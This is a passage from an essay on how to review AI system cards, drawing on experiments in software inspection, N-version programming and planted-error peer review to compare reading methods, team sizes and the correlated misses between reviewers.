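| Whole team's time to find defects, at JPL's average | 5 staff hours | 27 staff hours | 160 staff hours |

The meeting times leave out preparation. At the usual speeds for code, each reader's preparation takes about as long as the meeting. If the same is true of prose, each reader of a 300-page document needs about 40 hours, and five readers need about 200 staff hours. That is reasonably close to the 160 staff hours from JPL's records. JPL's teams probably worked a little faster than 15 pages an hour.

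Pages are a rough measure of how much there is to review. JPL's pages were single-spaced, and it counted a page with a diagram the same as a page of text. A system card may have pages of sample conversations that a reviewer can read quickly, and charts that take half an hour to check against the text. NASA also suggests that material needing more than a week's preparation may be too large for one inspection, which is a reason to divide a long card into parts.

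Someone who reads all 319 pages of the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card in an eight-hour day averages 40 pages an hour, more than two and a half times NASA's limit for requirements documents.

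## Experiments on how to read: checklists, scenarios and assigned perspectives

Since the 1990s, software researchers have run experiments to find out which way of reading catches the most defects. Many of these experiments used requirements documents, which resemble system cards more than code does.

### Four ways to read

Suppose the requirements for a cash machine include the rule "After three wrong PINs, the machine keeps the card."

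An ad hoc reader follows no set procedure and relies on experience. They may miss a problem with the rule.

In checklist reading, everyone on the team applies the same list of questions to the whole document. The questions usually come from defects found in earlier reviews. A typical question is whether the document clearly defines all interfaces. Checklists seldom include instructions for finding the answers.

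In this research, a scenario is a procedure for finding one class of defect, and each team member follows a different scenario. A reader looking for missing functions might list every event the machine could face and check that the document gives a response to each. That reader would notice if the requirements didn't cover a customer who walks away after entering two wrong PINs.

A perspective reader does a job that someone will later have to do with the document. One reader drafts a user's manual, another sketches a design and a third writes tests. The reader writing a test for the PIN rule needs to know whether three wrong PINs on three different days count, and finds that the rule doesn't specify this.

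Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, gave testers five questions to ask about each requirement while they wrote a test for it:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and how to judge the result?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the right value in the right units?
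4. Could a programmer reasonably interpret the requirement in another way?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the reader knows about the application?

Scenarios and assigned perspectives build on the work of Parnas and Weiss, who criticised Fagan's inspections for giving reviewers neither specific responsibilities nor a systematic way to carry them out.

### Checklists against scenarios

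Porter, Votta and Basili compared the first three methods in an experiment with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated it with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies. Participants worked in teams of three, so there were 16 student teams and 6 professional teams.

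Each team inspected a 24-page specification for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator, which had 42 known defects, and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control, which had 26. The defects were in the original documents or arose when the researchers adapted them, and none were planted deliberately. The researchers found these defects by inspecting the documents themselves, so they may have missed others.

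After two lectures and a practice inspection, the members of each team read a document alone for up to two hours and wrote down the defects they found. The team then met for up to two hours to agree on a joint list. Ad hoc readers had a list of defect types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Checklist readers also had detailed questions about those types, taken from several industrial checklists. In scenario teams, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. Because even the ad hoc readers had a list of defect types, the experiment partly tested whether detailed questions improve on a plain list.

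The table gives the average share of known defects on the teams' final lists.

| Method | Water level, students | Water level, professionals | Cruise control, students | Cruise control, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 17% | 24% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 43% | 45% | 33% |

Checklist teams did worse than ad hoc teams in every column, sometimes only slightly, and the difference was statistically significant among the professionals. Scenario teams did best throughout. Overall, student teams using scenarios found 51% of the defects and professional teams found 38%, compared with 35% and 21% for the other two methods combined.

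The scenarios covered only about half of the defects that the checklist did. Even so, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) report in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* that scenario readers in the original experiment found more of the defects their scenarios targeted than ad hoc and checklist readers did, and about as many of the others.

Individual readers found far fewer defects than teams. In one student team that read the cruise control document ad hoc, the members found 4, 6 and 7 of the 26 defects, or 15% to 27% each. The team's final list had 10, or 38%. The individual counts add up to 17, so the members often found the same defects.

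The professionals' results are shaky because each figure in their columns is the average of just two teams. Teams that used scenarios on their first document also had to use them on the second, because they were unlikely to forget the procedure. This weakness in the design meant that Porter and Votta could not rule out that these teams were more able.

The professionals also did much worse than the students in five of the six comparisons, and slightly worse in the sixth. Most of each document was in a formal notation that uses tables, and the students were taking a course in formal methods, so they may have found the notation easier to read. If so, knowing how to read this kind of document mattered about as much as the choice of reading method.

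### What the meetings added

Fagan believed that teams found most defects in the meeting. Porter and Votta tested this by comparing each member's own list of defects with the team's final list. They counted a defect as a meeting gain if nobody had noticed it before the meeting, and as a meeting loss if a member had written it down but the team left it off the final list.

Among professionals, 5.0% of the known defects were first found in meetings, while 6.7% were found by a reader but lost in the meeting. Among students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta concluded that meetings made no net difference. They suggested that defects were lost because members sometimes let colleagues talk them out of a real defect, or could no longer reconstruct what they had seen. The teams met within a day or two of reading. In industry the gap was often a week or two, so reviewers might forget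 more.

Later experiments agreed. Regnell and colleagues report that repetitions at Bari in Italy and Strathclyde in Scotland also found that losses offset gains.

Fagan could still be right about IBM's meetings, because his inspectors used their preparation mainly to understand the material, which left more for the meeting to find. In the experiment, each member had already spent up to two hours looking for defects. The document's authors were also absent from the meetings, whereas in industry they would normally attend and could answer questions. And detection rates don't count the false alarms a meeting removes. Still, a team whose members have read carefully could avoid most meeting losses by merging their written lists and requiring a reason for every item it drops.

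### Perspectives at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested assigned perspectives with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. Each person read four documents. Two were general, one about a cash machine (17 pages, 29 planted defects) and one about a parking garage (16 pages, 27 planted defects). The other two came from NASA's own work on flight dynamics and had 15 planted defects each.

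On the first day, everyone read one document of each kind using NASA's usual method, which relied on a list of known concerns. Two days later, each reader learned to read as a user, designer or tester and read the other two documents that way. The researchers treated three readers, one from each perspective, as a team, although the readers never met as one. They counted the different defects on the three readers' combined lists and averaged the results over every possible team.

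| Run and documents | Individuals, usual method | Individuals, perspectives | Simulated teams, usual method | Simulated teams, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, general | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

In 1995, the advantage for teams was statistically significant on both kinds of document. For individuals it was significant only on the general ones.

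All the readers used their usual method first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers considered a control group that would use the usual method on both days, but decided against it because they had few volunteers and had promised them training.

The change in conditions between the two runs may have mattered more than the method. Individual readers using the usual method found 14% of the defects in the NASA documents in 1994 and 47% in 1995, an increase of 33 percentage points. Switching to perspectives never added more than 8 points for individuals. Between the runs, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, which readers had found too long for one session at 27 pages, added a training session before each document, and moved readers from their own desks, where the telephone could interrupt them, to a classroom. The readers and some of the text were also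 different, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Experience in the assigned role made little difference. Some of the less experienced readers seemed to learn the method better, while experienced ones tended to return to their old habits. One experienced reader told the researchers, "I reverted to what I normally do."

### Perspectives against checklists at Bosch Telecom

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich ran a larger study at the German company Bosch Telecom, reported in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (1999). They trained 60 professional developers in three runs of 20, and the developers read program code in pairs. When a pair used a checklist, both members worked from the same 27 questions. In perspective-based reading, one member acted as a code analyst, who works out what each function does and compares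 it with the specification. The other acted as a tester, who invents inputs and traces by hand what the code would do with them.

Every pair used both methods on different pieces of code, which contained between 8 and 16 known defects. Half of the groups started with the checklist and half with perspectives, so practice is a much less likely explanation than it was at NASA. The perspective readers also had to hand in their notes, which let the researchers check that they had followed the procedure.

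Average detection rates ranged from 58% to 78% and were higher with assigned perspectives in all three runs. The advantage was statistically clear in the first and third runs and borderline in the second. The reported combined effect size is 1.08, or slightly more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. That figure is adjusted for comparing each pair with itself, which makes the effect look larger. The unadjusted figures give an advantage of 13, 9 and 15 percentage points in the three runs.

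Teams assigned perspectives also did well in a smaller experiment with 18 practitioners, who inspected software designs drawn as diagrams. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, report that these teams found 58% of the defects, 41% more than checklist teams found, so the checklist teams must have found about 41%.

### How much focus is too much

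Giving each reader a narrower task can also make a team worse. The Bosch Telecom researchers worked out when this happens for a team of two. If each reader with a checklist has a 50% chance of finding any given defect, independently of the other reader, both miss it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so the team finds 75% of defects.

Now give each reader a perspective that covers half of the defects. Let *H* be the chance of finding a defect inside a reader's own half and *L* the chance of finding one outside it. Each defect is inside one reader's half and outside the other's, so

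team detection rate = 1 − (1 − *H*)(1 − *L*).

The researchers simulated three cases:

| Inside own half (*H*) | Outside it (*L*) | Team detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 89% |
| 80% | 12% | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 64% |

In the first two cases, the team does better than the 75% it would manage with checklists. In the third, it does worse, because the perspectives make readers only slightly better at their own half and much worse at the other. A good perspective therefore has to help a reader find certain defects without making the reader ignore everything else. The scenarios in the original Porter experiment apparently did this.

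The simulation also shows that assigned perspectives can help even when they make readers' findings overlap more. In the first case, the two readers find the same defect more often than checklist readers would (37% of the time rather than 25%), but the team still finds more defects in total.

### Studies that found no advantage

At Osaka University, 59 students inspected design diagrams containing 15 planted defects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues report that the 38 students who read from an assigned perspective found 69% of the defects on average, and the 21 who used a checklist found 70%. When the researchers simulated teams of three, checklist teams did better in about 98% of comparisons for one software system and nearly all for the other.

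The near tie between individual readers is misleading. Perspective readers took an average of 51 minutes, at 10.2 minutes per defect, so they found about five defects each. Checklist readers took 63 minutes, at 6.2 minutes per defect, so they found about ten. Five defects out of 15 is 33%, not 69%, so the 69% must be the share of defects in the diagrams that each perspective reader received. These readers saw only the diagrams relevant to their role, while checklist readers saw them all. This also explains why the checklist teams did better, since all three members had read every diagram.

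Preparation probably contributed to the high rates for both methods. A week earlier, the students had studied the same software system and drawn some diagrams for it themselves.

Regnell and colleagues, at Lund University in Sweden, tested whether the three perspectives lead people to find different defects. They gave 30 students the cash machine and parking garage documents from the NASA study, with ten students reading as users, ten as designers and ten as testers. The students found about 25% of the defects on average. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them or which ones they were. Individual students differed far more. Among the five who read the cash machine document as users, one found 2 of the 29 defects and another found 13. All 15 readers of the parking garage document missed the same 6 of its 30 defects.

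This result is weaker evidence against perspectives than it may seem. Nobody in the study read ad hoc or with a checklist, so it doesn't show whether perspectives work better than either method. In the researchers' simulation, the test worked reliably only when a perspective raised the chance of finding its own type of defect by more than 20 to 30 percentage points. They argued from this that 30 students were enough to reveal fairly small differences, but a difference of that size is large when readers find only 25% of defects on average.

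The data also contain a mistake. In one appendix, the most successful student has a total of 13 defects. In another, which lists who found each defect, the same student has none. The comparison of which defects each perspective found in the cash machine document therefore left out this student's findings. A reviewer could have spotted the mistake by comparing two tables in the paper.

Results from Brazil were mixed. In *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004), undergraduates read one of the two general NASA documents with a checklist and the other from an assigned perspective the next day. In the first experiment, with 18 students, perspectives did better on one document and the checklist on the other. In the second, the two documents did not give conflicting results.

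By then, the list of known defects in the cash machine document had grown from 29 to 37, and the list for the parking garage from 27 to 32. Some of the additions were probably real defects that nobody had planted and that earlier researchers had not counted. If so, the detection rates in the earlier studies were somewhat too high.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from what the readers already knew. Three other groups repeated the Porter experiment with students, using the same two documents. Scenarios had no significant advantage at Bari or at Linköping in Sweden, and at Strathclyde they had a significant advantage only for the cruise control document. Regnell and colleagues describe an analysis by Hayes that combined these three studies with the original and the one at Lucent. Hayes found that the results varied too much to be estimates of a single effect,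 possibly because the American readers knew the notation better and were more likely to have driven a car with cruise control. The combined result still favoured scenarios, but with a wide margin of uncertainty.

Fabbri and colleagues note that experienced inspectors sometimes ignore the perspective procedure when they know the subject well. In a study of 66 students at the University of Maryland, reading from an assigned perspective helped those with low or medium experience but made no significant difference for the most experienced.

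More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. In an experiment with 48 students at Trondheim in Norway, those given more detailed instructions on reading from an assigned perspective took longer and reported fewer possible defects, and their detection rate was no higher.

The quality of the checklist probably matters too. The Bosch Telecom researchers list four common weaknesses of checklists:

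- They draw on past defects, so readers may overlook new kinds.
- They ask too many questions and rarely explain how to answer them.
- They don't make readers record their analysis, so nobody else can check it.
- They make every reader check everything, which can swamp readers in detail.

The Osaka group wrote its 20 questions with such weaknesses in mind and told readers where to look for each type of defect. The Bosch Telecom checklist had a similar layout, but its questions came from existing checklists and general books about the programming language. A checklist written for the document under review may therefore work about as well as assigned perspectives, even if a generic one does not.

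Most of the studies are also small. With two teams in a group, one unusually good reader can change the result. In studies this small, a method with a real advantage of 10 percentage points would often appear useless, and one with no advantage would sometimes appear to work.

Finally, every clearly favourable study had at least one author who helped develop the method it tested. Porter and Votta worked on both favourable scenario studies, and Laitenberger, who led the Bosch Telecom study, also co-wrote the NASA one. A method's developers may teach it better than others would, or they may unintentionally favour it when they design a study and judge what counts as a defect. The NASA researchers guarded against this bias by having two people mark each list without knowing which method the reader had used.

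The Bosch Telecom study, which has the strongest design, suggests that assigning perspectives helps a small team find roughly 10 percentage points more defects than a generic checklist does. An organisation that did not develop the method would probably gain less. The case for giving reviewers only a generic checklist is weaker still, since it did no better than a list of defect types in the Porter experiments.

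### A scenario for a system card

The scenarios used at Bosch Telecom have three parts: an introduction to the reader's role, instructions for working with the document, and a few questions to answer along the way. The same format can be used for the capability section of a system card, which reports what a model can do. This example is for the card of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and nobody has tested it in an experiment.

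*Role.* You design tests for dangerous abilities. You want to know whether the tests in this section would have revealed such an ability if Heron had it.

*Instructions.* List every conclusion in the section about what Heron can or cannot do. For each one, before you read how the developer tested it, write down the test you would run: the task, the people or tools involved, and the result that would worry you. Then compare your test with the developer's and note every important difference, with its page number. Answer these questions as you go:

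1. Does the card describe the tasks, the scoring and the number of attempts well enough for someone else to repeat the test?
2. Did the developer test the version of Heron that it plans to release, with the same tools?
3. Does the test measure the ability named in the conclusion, or something that is easier to measure?
4. What result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and did the developer choose that threshold before testing?
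5. Are the figures behind the conclusion the same wherever they appear, and does any other result in the card contradict it?
6. Which dangerous abilities on the developer's own published list have no test in this section?

Writing a test first makes it harder for the reader to accept the developer's approach just because it is the one described. The notes also let a second reviewer check the work.

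The table applies the scenario to one defect of each class.

| Class | Defect in Heron's card | Would the scenario expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation error | The virology score is 34% in a table and 43% in the text. | Probably, through question 5. |
| Reasoning error | Heron scored below professional virologists on a written exam, so the card concludes that it could not help a beginner grow a virus. | Probably, through question 3. The reader's own test would be likely to involve beginners. |
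| Omission | Heron will be able to run code and browse the web, but the developer tested it only as a chatbot. | Probably, through question 2, if the reader knows about the planned product. |
| Source error | The scoring program marked answers that timed out as wrong, so Heron's virology score is too low. | No. Question 1 might reveal that the card doesn't explain how the program treated timeouts. |

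Even within the first three classes, the scenario would not help a reader find every problem. It would not direct them to a wrong number that doesn't affect a conclusion about capability. It could not reveal a worrying test result that the developer left out, unless there were signs of it elsewhere in the card. Question 6 depends on the developer's list, so a reader would miss a danger that isn't on the list and that they don't think of themselves.

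## Adding reviewers: a live industrial experiment, and why reviewers miss the same defects

A better reading procedure helps each reviewer find more defects. An organisation can also add reviewers, but they help only if they find defects that their colleagues miss.

### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report an unusually realistic test of team size. Between June 1994 and December 1995, they studied 88 inspections of a compiler that developers at Lucent Technologies were writing for the company's telephone-switch programmers. The compiler had more than 55,000 lines of new code. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six who were writing the compiler and five who worked on other projects.

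Whenever a piece of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, a researcher randomly chose how to inspect it and which reviewers to use. A team had one, two or four reviewers besides the author. Some code went to two separate teams, and in some of those cases the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. The table shows how many inspections of each kind took place.

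| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, no repairs in between | Two teams, repairs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Each reviewer read the code individually, without a checklist, before the group met. Of the issues they recorded at meetings, 22% were false alarms and 60% concerned style or readability. The researchers counted only the other 18%, which were faults in what the code did or how efficiently it ran.

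Teams of two found more defects per thousand lines of code than single reviewers did, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting four reviewers into two teams didn't help, and neither did having a second pair inspect code that another pair had already inspected.

Larger teams used more staff time but didn't take longer to hold their meetings. The typical wait from the author's request to the end of the meeting was 10 working days for most arrangements, but 20 when two teams of two reviewers worked in turn, with repairs in between. The researchers stopped using that two-team arrangement after four inspections because they had promised to drop any arrangement that endangered the product. They also dropped single reviewers, who found too few defects.

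Four-person teams found no more defects than pairs did, and the reason is unclear. Each member of a four-person team found about as many defects while reading alone as each member of a pair. Reviewers also rarely found the same defects, so four reviewers' lists should have contained roughly twice as many as two reviewers' lists. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams wrongly rejected real defects, because they rejected more issues in their meetings.

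Chance is another possible explanation. Inspections typically found about 12 defects per thousand lines, or only about four in a 300-line piece. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from larger teams, because each inspection found so few defects, only 13 inspections had four reviewers, and results varied widely within every group. It is good evidence that doubling a team doesn't double the number of defects it finds, but weaker evidence that the third and fourth reviewers add nothing.

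### Who reviewed and what they reviewed

The researchers looked for other causes because the results varied so widely. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) built a statistical model of the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections. About half of the variation came from the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers took part. These factors accounted for about 22 times as much variation as team size, the number of teams and repairs combined. Once the model allowed for them, neither team size (*p* = 0.6) nor the number of teams (*p* = 0.5) had a detectable effect.

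The model counted 30 inspections as having one-person teams, but in 23 of them a second person read the same code separately, so the result doesn't mean that one reviewer is as good as two.

The size and purpose of the code probably mattered mainly because some pieces had more defects to find. Only the effect of the two reviewers clearly concerns the reviewing itself, and the model may overestimate it, because the researchers picked those two out of 11 after seeing which ones fitted the data. Still, reviewers differed greatly. Two raised few issues of any kind, and two others raised many that their colleagues rejected. The Lund experiment found similarly large differences between students who read the same document from the same perspective. An organisation that can assign only two reviewers should therefore choose them carefully.

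### Many teams reading one document

Experiments with more reviewers and a known number of planted errors had more favourable results. Martin and Tsai introduced N-fold inspection in *N-Fold inspection* (1990). In this method, several teams inspect the same document separately and a moderator merges their lists of errors. The pilot study used a 22-page requirements document for a railway traffic control system, with 99 planted errors. *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) confirmed the pilot's results with nine teams.

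In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi compare the railway results with those of their own trials, which used much shorter requirements documents for a costume shop and a missile launcher. Every team had three students.

| Document | Students | Average for one team | All teams together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Final year | 35% | 78% (nine teams) |
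| Costume shop, average of three trials | Final year | 39% | 83% (seven teams) |
| Missile launcher | Final year | 36% | 76% (eight teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 23% | 62% (eight teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20% | 59% (seven teams) |

Extra teams clearly helped. Experience mattered too, as seven or eight teams of first-year students found fewer errors than the same number of final-year teams. Extra time made little difference in the costume shop trials, where teams given 40 minutes did about as well as teams given 20. That document was only two pages long, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

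Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded one trial because the instructor had not told the students to look for missing information and functions, and the students found few such errors. Adding reviewers may therefore do little to uncover omissions if nobody asks the reviewers to look for them.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lucent's. The documents with planted errors contained far more errors, and the researchers knew the total, so a benefit was easier to detect. The teams also never met one another, so one team could not persuade another to dismiss a real defect.

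N-fold inspection takes a lot of staff time. Nine teams of three, with each person working six hours on the 22-page railway document, would spend 162 staff hours, or more than seven hours per page. JPL's inspections took a little over half an hour per page to find defects.

### What independent reviewers would catch

A simple formula shows how many defects the nine teams should have found if their misses had been statistically independent. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer finds a given defect. The chance that this reviewer misses it is 1 − *p*. If one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that *n* reviewers all miss the defect is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The share they catch between them is therefore

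share caught = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.30, one reviewer catches 30% of the defects, two catch 51% and three catch 66%.

The formula can also be used for teams, and *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) applies it to the railway trial. Nine independent teams that each had a 35% chance of finding any given error would have found 98% of the errors. The real teams found 78%, so they missed about ten times as many errors as the formula predicts.

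### Why difficulty makes reviewers miss the same defects

The formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the defects in a document are easy, and any one reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each of them, while the other half are hard, with a 5% chance. A single reviewer still catches 30% on average. Three reviewers catch 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, of the easy defects, but only 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the hard ones. Overall they catch 53%, less than the 66% given by the formula.

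| Reviewers | All defects equally hard (*p* = 0.30) | Half easy (0.55), half hard (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

The gap widens because the first few reviewers find most of the easy defects, leaving mainly hard ones for later reviewers. The gap would barely show in a test with one or two reviewers, but anyone who used the formula to plan a review by ten people would badly overestimate how many defects the group would catch.

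These reviewers don't influence one another, but their misses are still correlated, because a defect that one of them misses is more likely to be hard to find. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of missing a given defect, and if one reviewer has missed it, the chance that another does too rises to 79%. Using reviewers from different organisations doesn't prevent this, since they can find the same defects hard to spot.

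In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a general model of this effect for computer programs that fail on the same input. It applies equally well to reviewers. Let *θ* be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular defect, which is higher for harder defects. Averaged over all the defects in a document,

chance that two reviewers both miss a defect = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If the misses were independent, the chance that both reviewers miss a defect would be the square of the mean. The variance measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. It is zero if they are all equally hard, and otherwise it adds to the shared misses. In the example above, the mean is 0.70 and the variance is 0.0625, so two reviewers both miss 0.49 + 0.0625, or 55%, of the defects. At least one of them finds the other 45%, which is the figure in the table.

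Kantorowitz and colleagues saw this spread of difficulty in their own data. In one costume shop trial with 18 errors, the seven teams together missed three errors, and none of the other 15 was found by every team. Their model gives any one team a 90% chance of finding the easiest error, and the chance falls steadily to zero for harder errors. For final-year students, the model gives no chance of finding the hardest 20% of errors. On these assumptions, nine teams would find about 71% of the errors, which is much closer to the actual 78% than the formula's 98%. The 20% is only approximate, since the costume shop teams together found slightly more than 80% of the errors.

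If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of reviewers. Many source errors have a *p* of zero for people who have only the text of a system card. For example, a hundred readers can't discover that a scoring program counted timeouts as refusals if nothing in the card indicates it.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

The best-known test of whether people make mistakes independently involved writing programs rather than reviewing them. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. This works best if different programmers make different mistakes. The cost of writing several versions long limited the method's use, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language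 models write programs cheaply.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

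The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

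Programs from both universities failed on the same cases, despite the students' different backgrounds. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others also made. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Extra versions still helped, though correlated mistakes reduced the benefit. According to figures in the researchers' later reply to their critics, a single program failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, while groups of three failed on 0.004%.

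### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students attacked the study, arguing that the students who wrote its programs had worked too casually, that the programs had not been tested enough and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own project, the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

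In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. They also pointed out that UCLA's specification had prescribed much of the design, which left its programmers less room to differ, and that the UCLA project had not reported the failure rates needed for a comparison. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs more closely in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

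Better evidence came from a larger NASA project in which people at four universities wrote 20 programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the project. Knight and Leveson report that the project's researchers also found that failures were not independent. One of those researchers, John Kelly, had been among the critics.

The critics may be right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults, but they had no experiment comparing the two processes. The dispute did not overturn Knight and Leveson's conclusion, which was only that independence did not hold for their program and that nobody should assume it elsewhere without evidence. The tenfold excess is specific to their programs, so it can't predict how often reviewers of a system card will miss the same defect.

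### Choosing reviewers who miss different things

A defect that is hard to find with one method may be easy to find with another. If two reviewers use different methods, the covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's equation. The covariance measures whether defects that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, and it can be negative.

Suppose, as in the Bosch Telecom simulation, that two reviewers each specialise in a different half of the defects, with a 55% chance of finding each defect in their own half and a 5% chance of finding each of the others. Each finds 30% on average, but together they find 57%, more than the 51% that independent reviewers would find.

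*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* describes an experiment that tested this idea with 23 engineering students at Ohio State University. They inspected requirements documents in two ways. In one, they used a checklist. In the other, they built a model of the requirements, ran it through scenarios that a software tool had generated, and looked for defects in the results. The researchers then combined students' lists of defects to simulate teams. The table gives the estimated share of defects that every member of a team missed.

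| Documents | Team size | All used the checklist | All used the model | Half used each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 26% | 22% |
| Large | 2 | 53% | 29% | 25% |
| Medium | 4 | 32% | 15% | 4% |
| Large | 4 | 37% | 14% | 7% |

The mixed teams did best even though students using the checklist found fewer defects individually. The checklist was better for finding incorrect statements, while the model was better for finding missing and unnecessary ones. A somewhat weaker reviewer who works differently can therefore add more than another strong reviewer who works the same way. Assigned perspectives may have a similar benefit, since an experiment in *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) found less overlap between teams that used them than between checklist teams.

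Mixing computer science students with electrical engineering students made no clear difference. But all the students had the same training and source material, and the task needed little specialist knowledge from either field. So the result doesn't show that a virologist would add nothing to a team of machine learning researchers reviewing a card's virology tests.

The advantage of mixed methods is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics suggest. The same students appeared in many simulated teams, so the teams were not independent. The researchers also didn't know how many defects the documents contained. They estimated the number with a method called capture–recapture, which is itself less reliable when reviewers miss the same defects.

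### Estimating how many defects remain

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't count them all. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and check how many have marks. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Reviewers' lists can be used in the same way. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B also found half of all the defects, B's 10 imply a total of 20. In general,

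estimated total = (A's defects × B's defects) / defects on both lists

Here that is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two reviewers found 16 different defects between them, so about 4 should remain.

This calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. That is false when some defects are harder to find than others. A mostly finds the easy ones, so B will find a larger share of those than of the defects A missed. The two lists then overlap more than the calculation assumes, and the estimate is too low.

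In the earlier example, a document has 100 defects, half easy to find and half hard. Each of the two reviewers finds 30 on average, and about 15 are on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates the total at about 59. The reviewers have found about 45 different defects, so they would conclude that they had found three quarters of them, when they had found fewer than half.

Reviewers who look for different things can cause the opposite error. If one checks statistics and another checks biology, their lists of defects may hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everything, and the estimate will be far too high. If the lists share no defects, the formula involves dividing by zero and gives no estimate.

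At Lucent, Porter and colleagues tried using capture–recapture to measure catch rates while the project was still running. They abandoned it after checking whether their data met its assumptions, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. They had to compare defects found per thousand lines instead, so their experiment doesn't show what share of the defects any team caught.

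More elaborate versions of the method account for some defects being harder to find than others, but none can count defects that no reviewer could find. If two people read only the Heron card and produce identical lists of 12 defects, the formula estimates 12 defects in total and none remaining, however many source errors they could not detect from the card.

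## Planted errors in medical papers sent for peer review

Medical journals have run much larger planted-error trials than software researchers have, some with hundreds of reviewers. Like AI evaluation reports, medical papers describe a test, give its results and draw a conclusion, which makes them a closer comparison than code or software requirements.

### Blinding and signing at the BMJ

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. The average reviewer mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. *Peer review*, a BMJ editorial (Smith, 1997), reported that no reviewer found more than five and that 16% found none.

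Godlee and colleagues tested two proposed reforms: removing the authors' names from the paper (blinding) and making reviewers sign their reports.

| Authors' names | Reviewer's report | Average found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
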